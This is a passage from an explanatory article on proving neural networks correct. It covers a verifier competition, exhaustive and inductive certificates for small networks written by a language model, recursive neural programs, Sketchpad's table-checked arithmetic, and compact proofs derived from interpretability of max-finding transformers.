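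| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to a picture don't change its label | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The same | 123 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network here has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner solved every problem on that network. Some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided.

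The shares also depend on how people chose the problems. The CIFAR-100 and transformer sets exclude pictures that a simple method could already verify, and most problems had a time limit of a few minutes. But a problem also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample, which shows that the network lacks the property being checked. For one CIFAR-10 classifier trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN had earlier proved stability for 66% of the test pictures, while the network labeled 84% correctly. The verifier ran out of time on about 7%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

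Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One had 955 such failures, partly because of a late bug. The winner had one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. The designers had removed most images with known counterexamples from that set, so a false proof on it was unlikely to be caught.

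### Stability near one input

Most of the competition's problems concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs close to a given one. For the vision transformers, a picture is close if no color value differs from the original by more than 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. A proof of local robustness therefore covers only the pictures close to the given one.

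Robustness to small input changes is nearly irrelevant for an algorithmic task. Networks often read a digit as ten numbers, with a 1 in the position for that digit and 0s elsewhere, so changing a 7 to an 8 changes two of these numbers by a full unit. The points within 0.01 of an encoded 7 don't represent any other digit, so a robustness proof about them covers only one valid input. The proof also doesn't show that the network's answer is correct, since a network could consistently answer 13 to 7 + 5.

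Verifiers can handle broader properties. The safety certificates in the table must satisfy their conditions everywhere in a bounded space, and another set of problems compares a network's output with a linear formula in its inputs. A user could specify correctness for a maximum-finding network in much the same way, by requiring the output to be at least as large as each input and equal to one of them. The verifier would still have to find cases that make the proof manageable.

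For a floating-point adder, engineers can list the exponent differences from the specification before they look at the circuit, and they can reuse the list for the next design. The cases from splitting on a neuron depend on the network's weights and only sometimes have a clear meaning. In Bollig's exact maximum network, the first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, so splitting on it gives the same two cases as the algebraic proof. In his untidy network, splitting on the third neuron also gives these cases. But the first neuron is active when 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ is at least zero, and the second when 1.13x₂ is at least 0.1x₁, and neither condition determines which number is larger.

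ReluSplitter, one of the competition's tools for creating problems, exploits this by rewriting a network as another that computes exactly the same function but has more neurons that could be either active or inactive. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it is true. By contrast, rewriting an adder's gates wouldn't change the list of exponent differences.

### Networks written from a specification

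If a task has finitely many inputs, a proof can cover them directly and ignore the neurons' states. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) did this for small networks whose weights a language model had written. The model reads a plain-language description of the task and, without training examples, writes a short Python program that sets every weight of a network with a fixed architecture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program would be simpler for a standalone rule. They suggest networks written this way for cases that require a network, for example because it will run on a fixed accelerator or inside a larger model.

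Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined 15 such networks. One is an 8-bit arithmetic unit, which takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and one of five operations, so it has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 possible inputs. The certificate is a run of the network on all of them, which takes 4.5 seconds. This requires the weights and the specification, but no understanding of how the network works. They also prove that rounding can't change the results, whatever order a computer adds the numbers in.

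Earlier tests had found an error in one of the 15 networks, and enumeration confirmed it. The network, which finds the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399, had a constant of 4 that should have been 5, so its answer was one day off for every date. Correcting the constant made the answer right for every date.

Another network reads a 32-bit address to choose where to send internet traffic. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, but no route in the specification depends on more than the first 20 bits, and the network's weights for the other 12 are exactly zero. Running 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million, is therefore enough, since each stands for 4,096 addresses. Symbolic simulation does something similar in hardware when it sets irrelevant signals to X.

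### Sixteen-digit card numbers in 145 states

Payment card numbers contain a check digit, which catches most typing errors. The Luhn check doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 if the result has two digits, and then adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. For example, 7992 becomes 5 + 9 + 9 + 2 = 25 and is invalid, but 7997 gives 30 and is valid.

Testing all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits would take more than 4,000 years at the speed of the arithmetic unit's check, about 73,000 inputs per second. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used dynamic programming instead. Their program processes the string one digit at a time and records each neuron's running sum and the remainder required by the specification. If two prefixes lead to the same record, any continuation will have the same effect on both, so the program keeps only one.

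In the written network, the neurons in the hidden layer all depend on the same running total. Each digit contributes between 0 and 9, so the records multiply very slowly:

| Digits read | Possible strings | Distinct states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 19 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 145 |

The 145 states are the totals from 0 to 144. The program finds them in about 11,000 small steps by trying all ten digits from each state at each position. It then runs the rest of the network once for each final state and checks that the answer is "valid" for multiples of 10 and "invalid" for the others. The whole certificate takes a tenth of a second.

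ReLUs can recognize a particular total k by combining three neurons:

ReLU(S − k + 1) − 2ReLU(S − k) + ReLU(S − k − 1).

If S is a whole number, this is 1 when S = k and 0 otherwise. For example, at S = k + 2 it is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. One such bump at each valid total is enough to separate valid numbers from invalid ones. The dynamic program doesn't depend on this trick and would work on any network with the same layout, but it is fast only if the number of states stays small.

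### A template for Sudoku

A third method does require knowing how the network was constructed. One network checks whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid, meaning each row, column and 3 × 3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the grid, or about 2 × 10⁷⁷.

The network has 243 hidden neurons, one for each combination of a digit and one of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. If the digit appears n times in that group, the neuron computes ReLU(1 − n), which is 1 if the digit is missing and 0 if it is present. The output is "valid" only if all 243 neurons are 0.

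The certificate consists of a program that compares each weight with a template for this construction and a short counting argument that the template is correct. Each group has nine cells, so if none of the nine digits is missing, each must appear exactly once. The argument covers all the grids at once, but someone had to recognize what the neurons were counting before writing the template.

The certificate for the chess network, which decides whether the white king is in check, relies on the rules of the game. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Z3, an automatic solver for logic and arithmetic, construct a separate proof for each square where the king could stand. The king's square, like an adder's exponent difference, comes from the specification, and fixing it determines which other squares matter. This was the slowest of the certificates, at 63 seconds.

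### Results on old and new specifications

Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of the 15 networks, including the corrected calendar network. They proved that the tic-tac-toe network never loses and that the other 11 always answer correctly. Three of the 12 handle graphs, mazes or DNA sequences, and their proofs work differently because the inputs can be any length. Of the remaining three networks, one calculates income tax and is provably within $1.90 of the correct amount. The other two interpret noisy signals, so there is no exact answer to certify.

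These 15 networks came from earlier work, so they are weak evidence of how often a language model succeeds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore generated 30 new specifications at random. One defines an eight-digit code in which each digit goes through its own lookup table and multiplier, and the results must add up to a multiple of 13. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network for each specification in a fresh session. It was allowed to calculate constants in Python but not to run the network, and only its first submission counted.

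| Type of task | Certified exact at first submission |
|---|---|
| Check digits | 10 of 10 |
| Routing tables | 10 of 10 |
| Calendars | 5 of 5 |
| Tax schedules | 0 of 5 |

The tax networks were not exact to the cent, but they were never more than 11 cents off in a test of every whole-dollar income up to $2 million. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote 23 networks that passed, or 25 when it had more time to think and could run its code. Those totals include tax networks that were within a dollar, and Claude passed all 30 by that standard.

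Because the tables were random, the model can't have memorized these particular networks. But it had probably seen these types of task before, and the prompt hinted at a construction by mentioning a "per-digit table" as an example of something it could calculate. The ten check-digit networks all used essentially the same design. The result is good evidence that a current model can reliably write small networks for familiar kinds of rule, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for unfamiliar ones.

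### The same architectures trained on examples

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks on examples by gradient descent, the usual training method. They used the same architectures, or versions four times as wide, and chose the training settings separately for each task. They then trained three copies with the best settings. The written networks score 100% on all of these tests:

| Task | Training examples | Test | Accuracy after training |
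|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn check | 10.2 million numbers | New numbers | 49–51% |
| Day of the week | Dates from 1900 to 2099 | Other centuries | 7–15% |
| 8-bit addition | 1% of the unit's inputs | All other additions | 42–54% |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 999 | 1,000 to 3,999 | 0% |
| King in check | 20,000 positions | New positions | 89% |
| Routing | 3,000 addresses | New addresses | 98% |
| Sudoku | New grids at every step | New grids | 100% |

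On the Luhn test, the trained network did no better than guessing, which would give 50%. This is probably because the task offers no partial clues. If the digits are random, knowing any 15 of the 16 leaves the chance that the number is valid at exactly one in ten. Gradient descent works by small improvements, but a network that has learned to use only some of the digits does no better than one that has learned nothing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a related theorem about a family of checksums. The theorem doesn't strictly imply their Luhn result, but they describe the two as consistent.

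The comparison is lopsided, as the paper points out, because the language model reads the rule while gradient descent sees only examples. Dates from two centuries don't determine the calendar in the other centuries, so no method using those dates alone could be sure of getting the rest right. More data would also help with some tasks. In earlier experiments with ten to a hundred times as many examples, trained networks reached 100% on routing.

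Sudoku is the most interesting case for certification because a proof is available only for the written network, even though a trained one can have the same architecture and test score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had expected training to fail, but all the trained networks gave the right answer on all 12,000 test grids. These networks may well be correct on all 9⁸¹ grids. But nobody can test that many, and the template applies only to weights that match it, which trained weights almost certainly won't.

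### Faulty variants that testing missed

To compare certificates with testing, Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately damaged four of the written networks. They made 200 variants of each by changing a single weight or bias: setting it to zero, adding or subtracting 1, or reversing its sign. The certificates showed that 567 of the 800 variants gave a wrong answer for at least one input. The others were still exact. A test with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the faulty ones, or 7.4%:

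| Network | Faulty variants | Missed by the test |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Routing | 158 | 29 |
| Luhn check | 51 | 12 |

The results differ because the arithmetic unit has only 327,680 inputs, so the test covers a good part of them. In the routing network, a neuron may matter for a single route. A fault limited to addresses that begin with one particular 20-bit pattern affects about one address in a million, so 20,000 random addresses have only about a 2% chance of including one. The Pentium's division bug affected a far smaller share of inputs.

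Random changes to single weights may not be typical of real mistakes. The one real mistake in the original 15 networks, the wrong constant in the calendar, would have shown up on the first date anyone tried. Testers who knew the routing table could also have picked an address from each route, which should have caught many of the faults that random addresses missed.

### Why these checks are cheap

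Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their certificates take so little time because the weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions and few neurons are active, so the networks have few reachable states.

Small weights alone are not enough, as Sälzer and Lange's result shows even for weights with only three possible values. In the Luhn network, the hidden neurons share one running total, so 145 states describe all of them. If eight neurons each had a separate total with 145 possible values, there could be 145⁸ combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is more than the number of card numbers. The number of states stays small because the language model organized the calculation around a single quantity, the one in the specification.

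Ordinary training gives no reason to expect such an arrangement, because it adjusts every weight by small fractional amounts solely to reduce the error. In a trained network of the same shape, each of the 192 hidden neurons would normally have its own weights for all 160 inputs. Two different beginnings of a card number would then almost never produce identical sums in every neuron, even if the network would give the same output for both whatever digits followed. The number of states would multiply by about ten with each digit, and the dynamic program would list all 10¹⁶ strings.

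Exact zeros are just as important for the routing network. Training would probably leave small nonzero weights on the 12 bits that don't matter, so a check would have to cover all 4.3 billion addresses instead of a million patterns. At the same speed, that would take about 26 hours instead of 23 seconds, which is inconvenient but possible. The origin of the weights hardly matters for a domain as small as the arithmetic unit's, since anyone can run a trained network on all 327,680 inputs in seconds. That would check the network completely, at least for the order of additions used in the run.

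## Checking each step once to cover inputs of every length

Testing a network on every input is possible only if input length is limited, but the numbers in an addition can have any number of digits. The proof of SRT division covers divisions of any length by checking one general step. The same approach works for a neural network if it performs its task in steps and each step has only finitely many possible cases. We can then run the network once on each case and use induction to extend the result to inputs of every length.

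### Learned programs that call themselves

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) gave what they believed to be the first proof of this kind for a learned program. They used an existing design, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which a small network acts as a controller. At each step the controller reads a few symbols from a scratch pad and selects an action, such as writing a digit, moving a pointer or calling a subprogram. It also carries a hidden state, a list of numbers, from one step to the next.

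For addition, the scratch pad has rows for the two numbers, the carries and the answer. In the original version, the program works through the columns in a loop, and the hidden state keeps changing throughout the sum. After 500 columns it may have a value that never occurs in a shorter sum, so passing tests on short sums doesn't prove that the program will add long ones correctly. Cai and colleagues changed the training examples so that the program adds one column and then calls itself to do the rest. The design resets the hidden state to zero at every call, so it keeps no information from earlier columns, and each call takes a fixed number of steps.

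A call can then involve only two neighbouring columns, and 20,181 addition problems cover every possible pair. The trained controller handled all of them correctly, which proves it can add numbers of any length. Cai and colleagues built the set assuming that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, but they say they could drop these assumptions.

The recursive and non-recursive versions of addition were both right on every sum that Cai and colleagues tried, up to 5,000 digits, but only the recursive version has a proof of correctness. Testing did show a difference for quicksort, a standard sorting method. After training on four examples with five-element arrays, the non-recursive program sorted 20% of the 22-element arrays and none of the 70-element ones, while the recursive program sorted them all.

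| Task | Training examples | Inputs needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 20,181 sums |
| Topological sort (listing a graph's nodes so that every arrow points forward) | 6 | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4 | One array of 10 numbers |
| Bubble sort, modified | 3 | One array of 10 numbers |

One array is enough for quicksort because the controller receives only the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether one element is no larger than another, and never the numbers. Sorting 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7 produces every sequence of answers that can occur within a call. The original bubble sort gave the controller the digits, which made the list of situations much longer, so Cai and colleagues replaced them with a comparison. They also simplified quicksort, because an earlier version that worked just as well in tests was too complicated for them to list its situations.

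These proofs depend on that list being complete. Cai and colleagues derived the list by reasoning about the correct program, and for every task except addition they then generated random inputs until they had covered it. If they had overlooked a situation, the proof would have a gap, much like the gap left when someone wrongly assumes that a table entry is unreachable.

### Networks with a fixed set of states

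A designer can also restrict a network's memory to a few permitted values instead of resetting it. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) does this for graph algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for shortest paths. Every node and edge is always in one of a few states. At each step, a node receives a message from exactly one neighbour, whereas an ordinary network would average over all of them. A node's next state therefore depends on a few discrete values, and a person can list every combination.

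Edge lengths and distances can be any number, so they don't fit into a fixed set of states. The network stores them separately and uses them only to choose between neighbours. The states determine when built-in operations copy and add them.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained these networks on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 1,600. The networks scored 100% on all six algorithms at every size. On shortest paths with 1,600 nodes, an earlier design got 84.5% of the nodes right but solved no graph completely. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then checked by hand their trained networks' state transitions and the rule for choosing a neighbour. This check guarantees the right answer on graphs of any size.

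Both projects had to show the network the intermediate steps of a known algorithm during training. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried training networks without these steps on breadth-first search, which explores a graph in layers around a starting node. No network reached a perfect score. The best ones used their available states to number the layers, and failed on graphs with more layers than states.

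*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports something similar for sorting. A discrete network trained on lists of 16 numbers executed the algorithm perfectly on lists of 64 and 128, but only with considerable knowledge of the algorithm built into its design and training. The same paper also examines a conventional network trained to imitate insertion sort. Its internal values often contained the sorted list before the algorithm should have finished, so the network was evidently not following the algorithm's steps, and checking those steps would prove nothing about it.

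### An addition in Sketchpad

Sketchpad applies the idea to a general-purpose language model. Mohsenvand started with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 0.8 billion parameters that accepts images, and trained a small set of additional weights. The system keeps its working on a sheet, a grid of cells that are each blank or hold a digit. A conventional program lays out the problem, shows the model three cells as a small picture, writes down the model's output and moves on to the next three cells. The model's only other input is a symbol for the current operation, so it does not receive the rest of the sheet or its own earlier outputs.

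To add 957 and 68, the controlling program shows the model one column at a time, from the right:

| Carry | Top digit | Bottom digit | Model's output | Effect on the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 7 | 8 | 15 | Write 5, carry 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | Write 2, carry 1 |
| 1 | 9 | blank | 10 | Write 0, carry 1 |
| 1 | blank | blank | 1 | Write 1 |
| blank | blank | blank | halt | None |

The sheet now shows 1,025. The carry can only be blank or 1, because the largest possible column sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Each of the other two cells can be blank or one of ten digits, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. Adding two thousand-digit numbers takes about a thousand steps, but the model's input at each step is one of these 242 views.

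The model's view at each multiplication step contains a digit from each number and a carry. For 7 × 8 with a carry of 5, which makes 61, it outputs the digit 1, the carry 6 and a code for the next operation. The carry never exceeds 8, because 9 × 9 + 8 is 89. This gives 1,100 possible views, and the other steps of long multiplication add 453.

Division is harder because a quotient digit depends on the whole remainder and the whole divisor, which don't fit into three cells. The model therefore estimates the digit from the leading digits of both. To divide 4,100 by 59, it first has to find how many times 59 goes into 410. It reads 4, 1 and 5 and estimates 8 from 41 ÷ 5. The program then has the model calculate 410 − 8 × 59, and a borrow left over at the end shows that 8 is too large. The model lowers the estimate to 7, which is still too large, and then to 6, which is correct.

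The system first scales both numbers, if necessary, so that the divisor's first digit is at least 5. The computer scientist Donald Knuth proved that the estimate is then never too small and never more than 2 too large. This procedure finds and corrects overestimates, whereas an SRT divider can't recover from an unacceptable digit. The three tables for estimating, lowering and subtracting have 400, 9 and 242 views, which brings the total to 2,446. Square roots and greatest common divisors need no additional views.

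Mohsenvand trained the model on the same 2,446 views that he later used to check it. Memorizing them is good enough here, because the controlling program never shows the model anything else. Usually, testing a network on its training examples is not very informative, since it may have memorized them and still fail on new ones. The model got 12 of the views right before this training and all of them right afterwards. The whole check takes three and a half minutes on a laptop.

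### From single views to whole calculations

Mohsenvand's main theorem is about two runs of the controlling program on the same problem. One run uses the network, and the other, the reference run, looks up each output in a correct table. By the theorem, the two runs agree at every step of every problem if and only if the network gives the correct output for every view that occurs in a reference run.

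The proof in one direction is a short induction. Both runs start with the same sheet. Suppose the sheets are still the same after t steps and the program is at the same place in both. The program then shows the network the same three cells in both runs. The network is right on that view, so its output matches the table, and the program writes the same symbols and moves to the same place. The runs therefore also agree after t + 1 steps. This argument does not depend on the length of the calculation.

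For the other direction, suppose the network is wrong on some view that a reference run reaches. The network's run then diverges from the reference run at that view, if it hasn't already, as long as different outputs leave different marks on the sheet. A complete check must therefore cover every view that a calculation can reach. Mohsenvand proved the theorem in Lean, a theorem prover.

So far this shows only that the network does whatever the reference procedure does. The procedure must also be a correct method of arithmetic, and it must never reach a view outside the table. For addition, both facts follow from an invariant. After k columns, let A and B be the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two inputs, S the number formed by the k digits written so far, and c the carry. Then

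A + B = S + c × 10ᵏ, where c is 0 or 1.

The next column has digits a and b, and the model replaces a + b + c with a new digit s and a new carry c′, where a + b + c = s + 10c′. Adding a × 10ᵏ and b × 10ᵏ to the left side of the invariant therefore turns the right side into

S + s × 10ᵏ + c′ × 10ᵏ⁺¹,

which is the invariant for k + 1 columns. It plays the same part as the bound on the remainder in SRT division. It is simpler because only a single symbol passes from one column to the next, whereas a divider has to pass on a long remainder.

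Mohsenvand has not proved these facts in Lean for the actual controlling program. He relies on the program's layouts and on the textbook proofs of the procedures. There is some reason to doubt the assumption that calculations stay inside the table, because the corresponding assumption was false for the Pentium. But unlike the Pentium's divider, Sketchpad's program checks at every step that the view is in the table, and none of Mohsenvand's experiments produced a view outside it.

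### When steps can read earlier steps

Language models usually do long calculations by chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps and able to reread all of them before writing the next. The text that a step depends on keeps growing, so there is no finite list of situations to check. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is enough for every network in this setting. He constructs a family of networks that, for any finite set of tests, includes one that passes them all and fails later.

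Their task is trivial. There are two possible states, u and v. The calculation starts in u, and each input leaves the state unchanged, so the right answer is always u. Each network contains a lookup, which gives the correct state a logit of R and the other state 0. It also contains one attention head, a component that averages over the text so far. At step i, if all answers so far have been right, the head adds

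4R(i + 2) / (E + 2i + 6)

to the logit of v, where E is a constant that depends on how much attention the head pays to the first token. The network goes wrong once this amount exceeds R, which happens when 2i is greater than E − 2.

With E = 2,005, the head adds about 0.6% of R at the first step. It adds slightly less than R at step 1,001 and slightly more at step 1,002. The network then switches to v and stays there. Increasing E can postpone this failure by any number of steps. If the same network had access to only the current state and input, as in Sketchpad, the amount the head adds would never grow and the network would always be right.

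The tester chooses the tests first, and the theorem then supplies a network that passes them. The theorem covers networks with one lookup and one such head, in exact arithmetic, with no limit on E. This rules out any finite test that works for all networks when the tester sees only their outputs. Mohsenvand goes further and states that no finite test certifies a model that reads its earlier steps. The theorem doesn't show that any particular language model has this flaw, and it doesn't exclude proofs that use the weights. Someone who could read E from the weights could calculate exactly when the network would fail.

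Mohsenvand also proves that a model can read the whole text and still be right at every length. This holds if the earlier text can never change any logit by more than some amount τ, and every margin measured without that text is greater than 2τ. The networks in his counterexample don't meet this condition, because the head's contribution eventually approaches 2R. He doesn't establish a limit τ for a trained language model, which would require a proof about its behaviour on texts of unlimited length.

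In exact arithmetic, E can take infinitely many values, but a fixed-precision format has only finitely many numbers, so it allows only finitely many networks of a given size. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with fixed precision and no information about the positions of tokens. They prove that if two such networks agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on every string, and they give a formula for that length. So if one of the two networks is correct on all strings, checking that the other agrees with it up to that length is enough to show that the other is correct too.

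The problem is the number of strings. Henry and colleagues show that any bound of the kind they derive must grow at least in proportion to the number of values in the format, and float16 has about 65,000. Even a two-symbol alphabet gives more than 10³⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) considers transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the input gets longer. No program can calculate a sufficient test length for these networks, even when they have only two layers. The proof turns an equation between polynomials into a network that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation. So no automatic method can determine, for every pair of such networks, whether they always agree, though a proof may still exist for a particular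 network.

### The comparison on 220 problems

Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in Mohsenvand's comparison with other models. Counting the correct answers by length shows where some of the others failed:

| System | Sums of 10–100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) | Products (120) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 60 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
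| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, before the extra training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

The three strongest of the other models made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Nine of Gemini's 13 failures occurred because it reached its 32,768-token limit, which a user would notice. The errors from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came without warning and affected between one and 637 digits of an answer.

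Each model tried each problem once, so the difference between 220 and 217 could easily be due to chance. The test is useful for Sketchpad mainly because it also runs the controlling program, which the certificate doesn't cover.

### Errors before and after the arithmetic

The certificate can't show that the calculation on the sheet is the one the user needed. Mohsenvand trained a second version of the model to hold a conversation and decide when to use the sheet. On new phrasings, it wrote the right calculation for 96.7% of equations but only 92.8% of word problems. Suppose someone buys three boxes of 24 pens and gives away ten pens. The right calculation is 3 × 24 − 10 = 62. If the model writes 3 × (24 − 10) instead, the sheet does the arithmetic correctly but the user gets 42 instead of 62.

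A further theorem covers chains of calculations, where later calculations use earlier results. If the final answer is wrong, then at least one calculation was wrong or received the wrong numbers, or the system combined correct results wrongly. The proof is another induction. If the earlier results are right and the system passes on the right numbers, then a correct calculation gives the right next result. The chance of a wrong final answer is therefore at most the sum of the chances of these failures. The certificate removes the network's arithmetic from that sum but leaves the other terms unchanged.

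Sketchpad uses such chains for school algebra, and it checks the answers separately. For example, the expansion of (x + 2)⁵ has the coefficients 1, 10, 40, 80, 80 and 32. Setting x to 1 shows that they must add up to 3⁵ = 243, and they do. This check catches any single wrong coefficient, but it misses two errors that cancel each other.

Even with exact arithmetic, the conversational version solved 49.1% of 1,069 school word problems that Mohsenvand had not used before, compared with 54.9% for the original model. It also did worse on the problems where it didn't use the sheet, so he attributes the drop to its multi-step reasoning.

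### How much of the work the network does

One could object that the network contributes little, because the controlling program lays out the division, brings down the digits and decides where to look next. The network supplies 2,446 small answers, which a few lines of ordinary code could supply much faster. A division to ten decimal places typically takes Sketchpad seven seconds on a laptop.

This is mostly right as an account of what the network has learned. In multiplication, the network's output does choose the next operation, but in division and square roots, the program fixes the main loop and the network's outputs only decide which branch to take. The certificate is not evidence that a language model has discovered long division or could carry it out unaided.

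The objection doesn't weaken the guarantee. A hardware divider also has a fixed loop around a lookup table, and the Pentium's table was about the same size. The Pentium's missing entries showed that a correct loop is not enough if the table is wrong. Sketchpad's controlling program is ordinary code, a few hundred lines for each procedure, so a theorem prover could in principle handle it too.

A more serious difficulty is that the method needs a complete table of correct answers, and anyone with that table could use it directly. As with the networks written from specifications, the certificate is useful mainly when the calculation has to run inside a network. The method also applies beyond arithmetic. Mohsenvand describes how Lewandowski and colleagues checked an existing language model on all 1,857 rules of a system that can carry out any computation.

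### Shortest paths on graphs of any size

The controlling program can be much simpler if the network keeps track of its own progress. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified such a network for shortest paths, one of the networks whose weights a language model had written. Its controlling program only has to apply the same layer repeatedly.

The network gives each node a number that measures how close it is to the source. The source starts with 4,096 and every other node with 0. In each round, a node subtracts the length of the connecting edge from each neighbour's number, and replaces its own number with the largest result if that result is greater. At the end, a node's distance from the source is 4,096 minus its number.

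Take a source S with an edge of length 5 to A and an edge of length 1 to B, and let an edge of length 2 join A and B:

| Round | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,096 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,091 | 4,095 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 4,093 | 4,095 |

In the first round, A's distance is based only on the direct edge. In the second, the shorter route through B reduces it to 3.

The invariant is that after t rounds, a node's number is 4,096 minus the length of its shortest route with at most t edges, or 0 if there is no such route or it is too long. The shortest route with at most t + 1 edges either has at most t edges or goes from the source to a neighbour in at most t edges and then to the node. The update takes the best of these possibilities, so the invariant still holds after the next round. In a graph with n nodes, a shortest route never needs more than n − 1 edges, so n − 1 rounds are enough.

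The remaining step is to check that the network's weights carry out this update. A node combines its own number c with the best offer m from its neighbours by calculating ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c), which should equal the larger of the two. The edges have whole-number lengths from 1 to 5, so c lies between 0 and 4,096 and m between −5 and 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested all 16.8 million pairs in two seconds. Together with the induction, this test covers every graph with such edges, whatever its size or shape.

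The proof also shows exactly where the network stops working. A node's number can't fall below 0, so the network reports any distance above 4,096 as 4,096. The first error should come at the 820th edge along a chain of edges of length 5, where the distance is 4,100, and at the 4,097th edge if the edges have length 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote down both predictions before running the network, and both were right. The network had passed every earlier test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but no distance in such a graph can exceed 199 × 5 = 995, so those tests could not have revealed the limit. A result of exactly 4,096 may be correct or may stand for a longer distance, so a user should treat it as a warning.

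A similar network finds distances in a maze. Each cell's update depends only on the cell itself and its four neighbours, so checking 80 local configurations covers mazes of every size, at least for the first 1.39 million rounds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same design, but four times as wide, on mazes of 10 × 10 cells. These networks got about 99% of the cells right at that size, but at most 0.15% on mazes of 30 × 30 cells. Training had produced an update that was nearly right on small mazes, rather than the exactly right one that an induction needs, and the errors accumulated as the update was repeated.

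## Proofs built on the algorithm a trained network has learned

A network trained in the ordinary way has no template, reset rule or fixed set of states that a proof could start from. To prove something about it without running every input, researchers first have to find out how it computes its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by recovering the algorithm from the network's weights and internal values. Gross and colleagues turned one such explanation into proofs, and later researchers have tried the method on other small tasks.

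### What a compact proof consists of

A proof of this kind has two parts. The first is a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network then proves a minimum accuracy for it. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

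Two such programs are trivial. One always returns 0%, and the other runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. Gross described an easy compromise to Daniel Filan in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Running the network on only half the inputs, chosen from those it gets right, proves 50% accuracy with half the computation. A compact proof has to offer a better tradeoff between computation and proven accuracy.

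It does so by grouping inputs and bounding the worst result in each group. An explanation of the network suggests which inputs belong together and which parts of the weights need an exact calculation. For the remaining parts, the program assumes the most harmful values possible. A wrong explanation therefore makes the proved accuracy too low but can't make the proof invalid. Setting a signal to X in symbolic simulation is safe for the same reason.

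### How the network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers, each with one attention head, to find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number a score, converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, and uses them to take a weighted average of what it copies from each number.

The trained networks give larger numbers higher attention scores. The score rises by about 1.24 for each unit, and attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so a number gets about e¹·²⁴ ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The head then copies the number it attends to, and a number that receives all the attention raises its own logit by about 21.7 relative to the average of the other logits.

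These averages give a rough estimate of the margin. For the list 12, 50, 49, 30, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and 23% to 49, so the margin is about 0.55 × 21.7, or 12. For the list 49, 49, 50, 49, the three 49s together get 47%, and the margin is only about 1.5. The network also has a direct path from the last number to the output, which adds values of around 2.5 to the logits. These are too small to change the answer for the first list, but they could change it for the second.

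All 151 networks worked this way, although each was trained from a different random starting point. Their average accuracy of 99.92% means a typical network gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million lists wrong. No proof could show that such a network is exact, so the aim was to prove a minimum accuracy.

### From every list to three numbers at a time

The first shortcut uses only the network's architecture. Take one wrong answer, and let wᵢ be the exponential of the score of the i-th number. Let mᵢ be the margin over that wrong answer if the i-th number received all the attention, including the contribution of the direct path. The actual margin is

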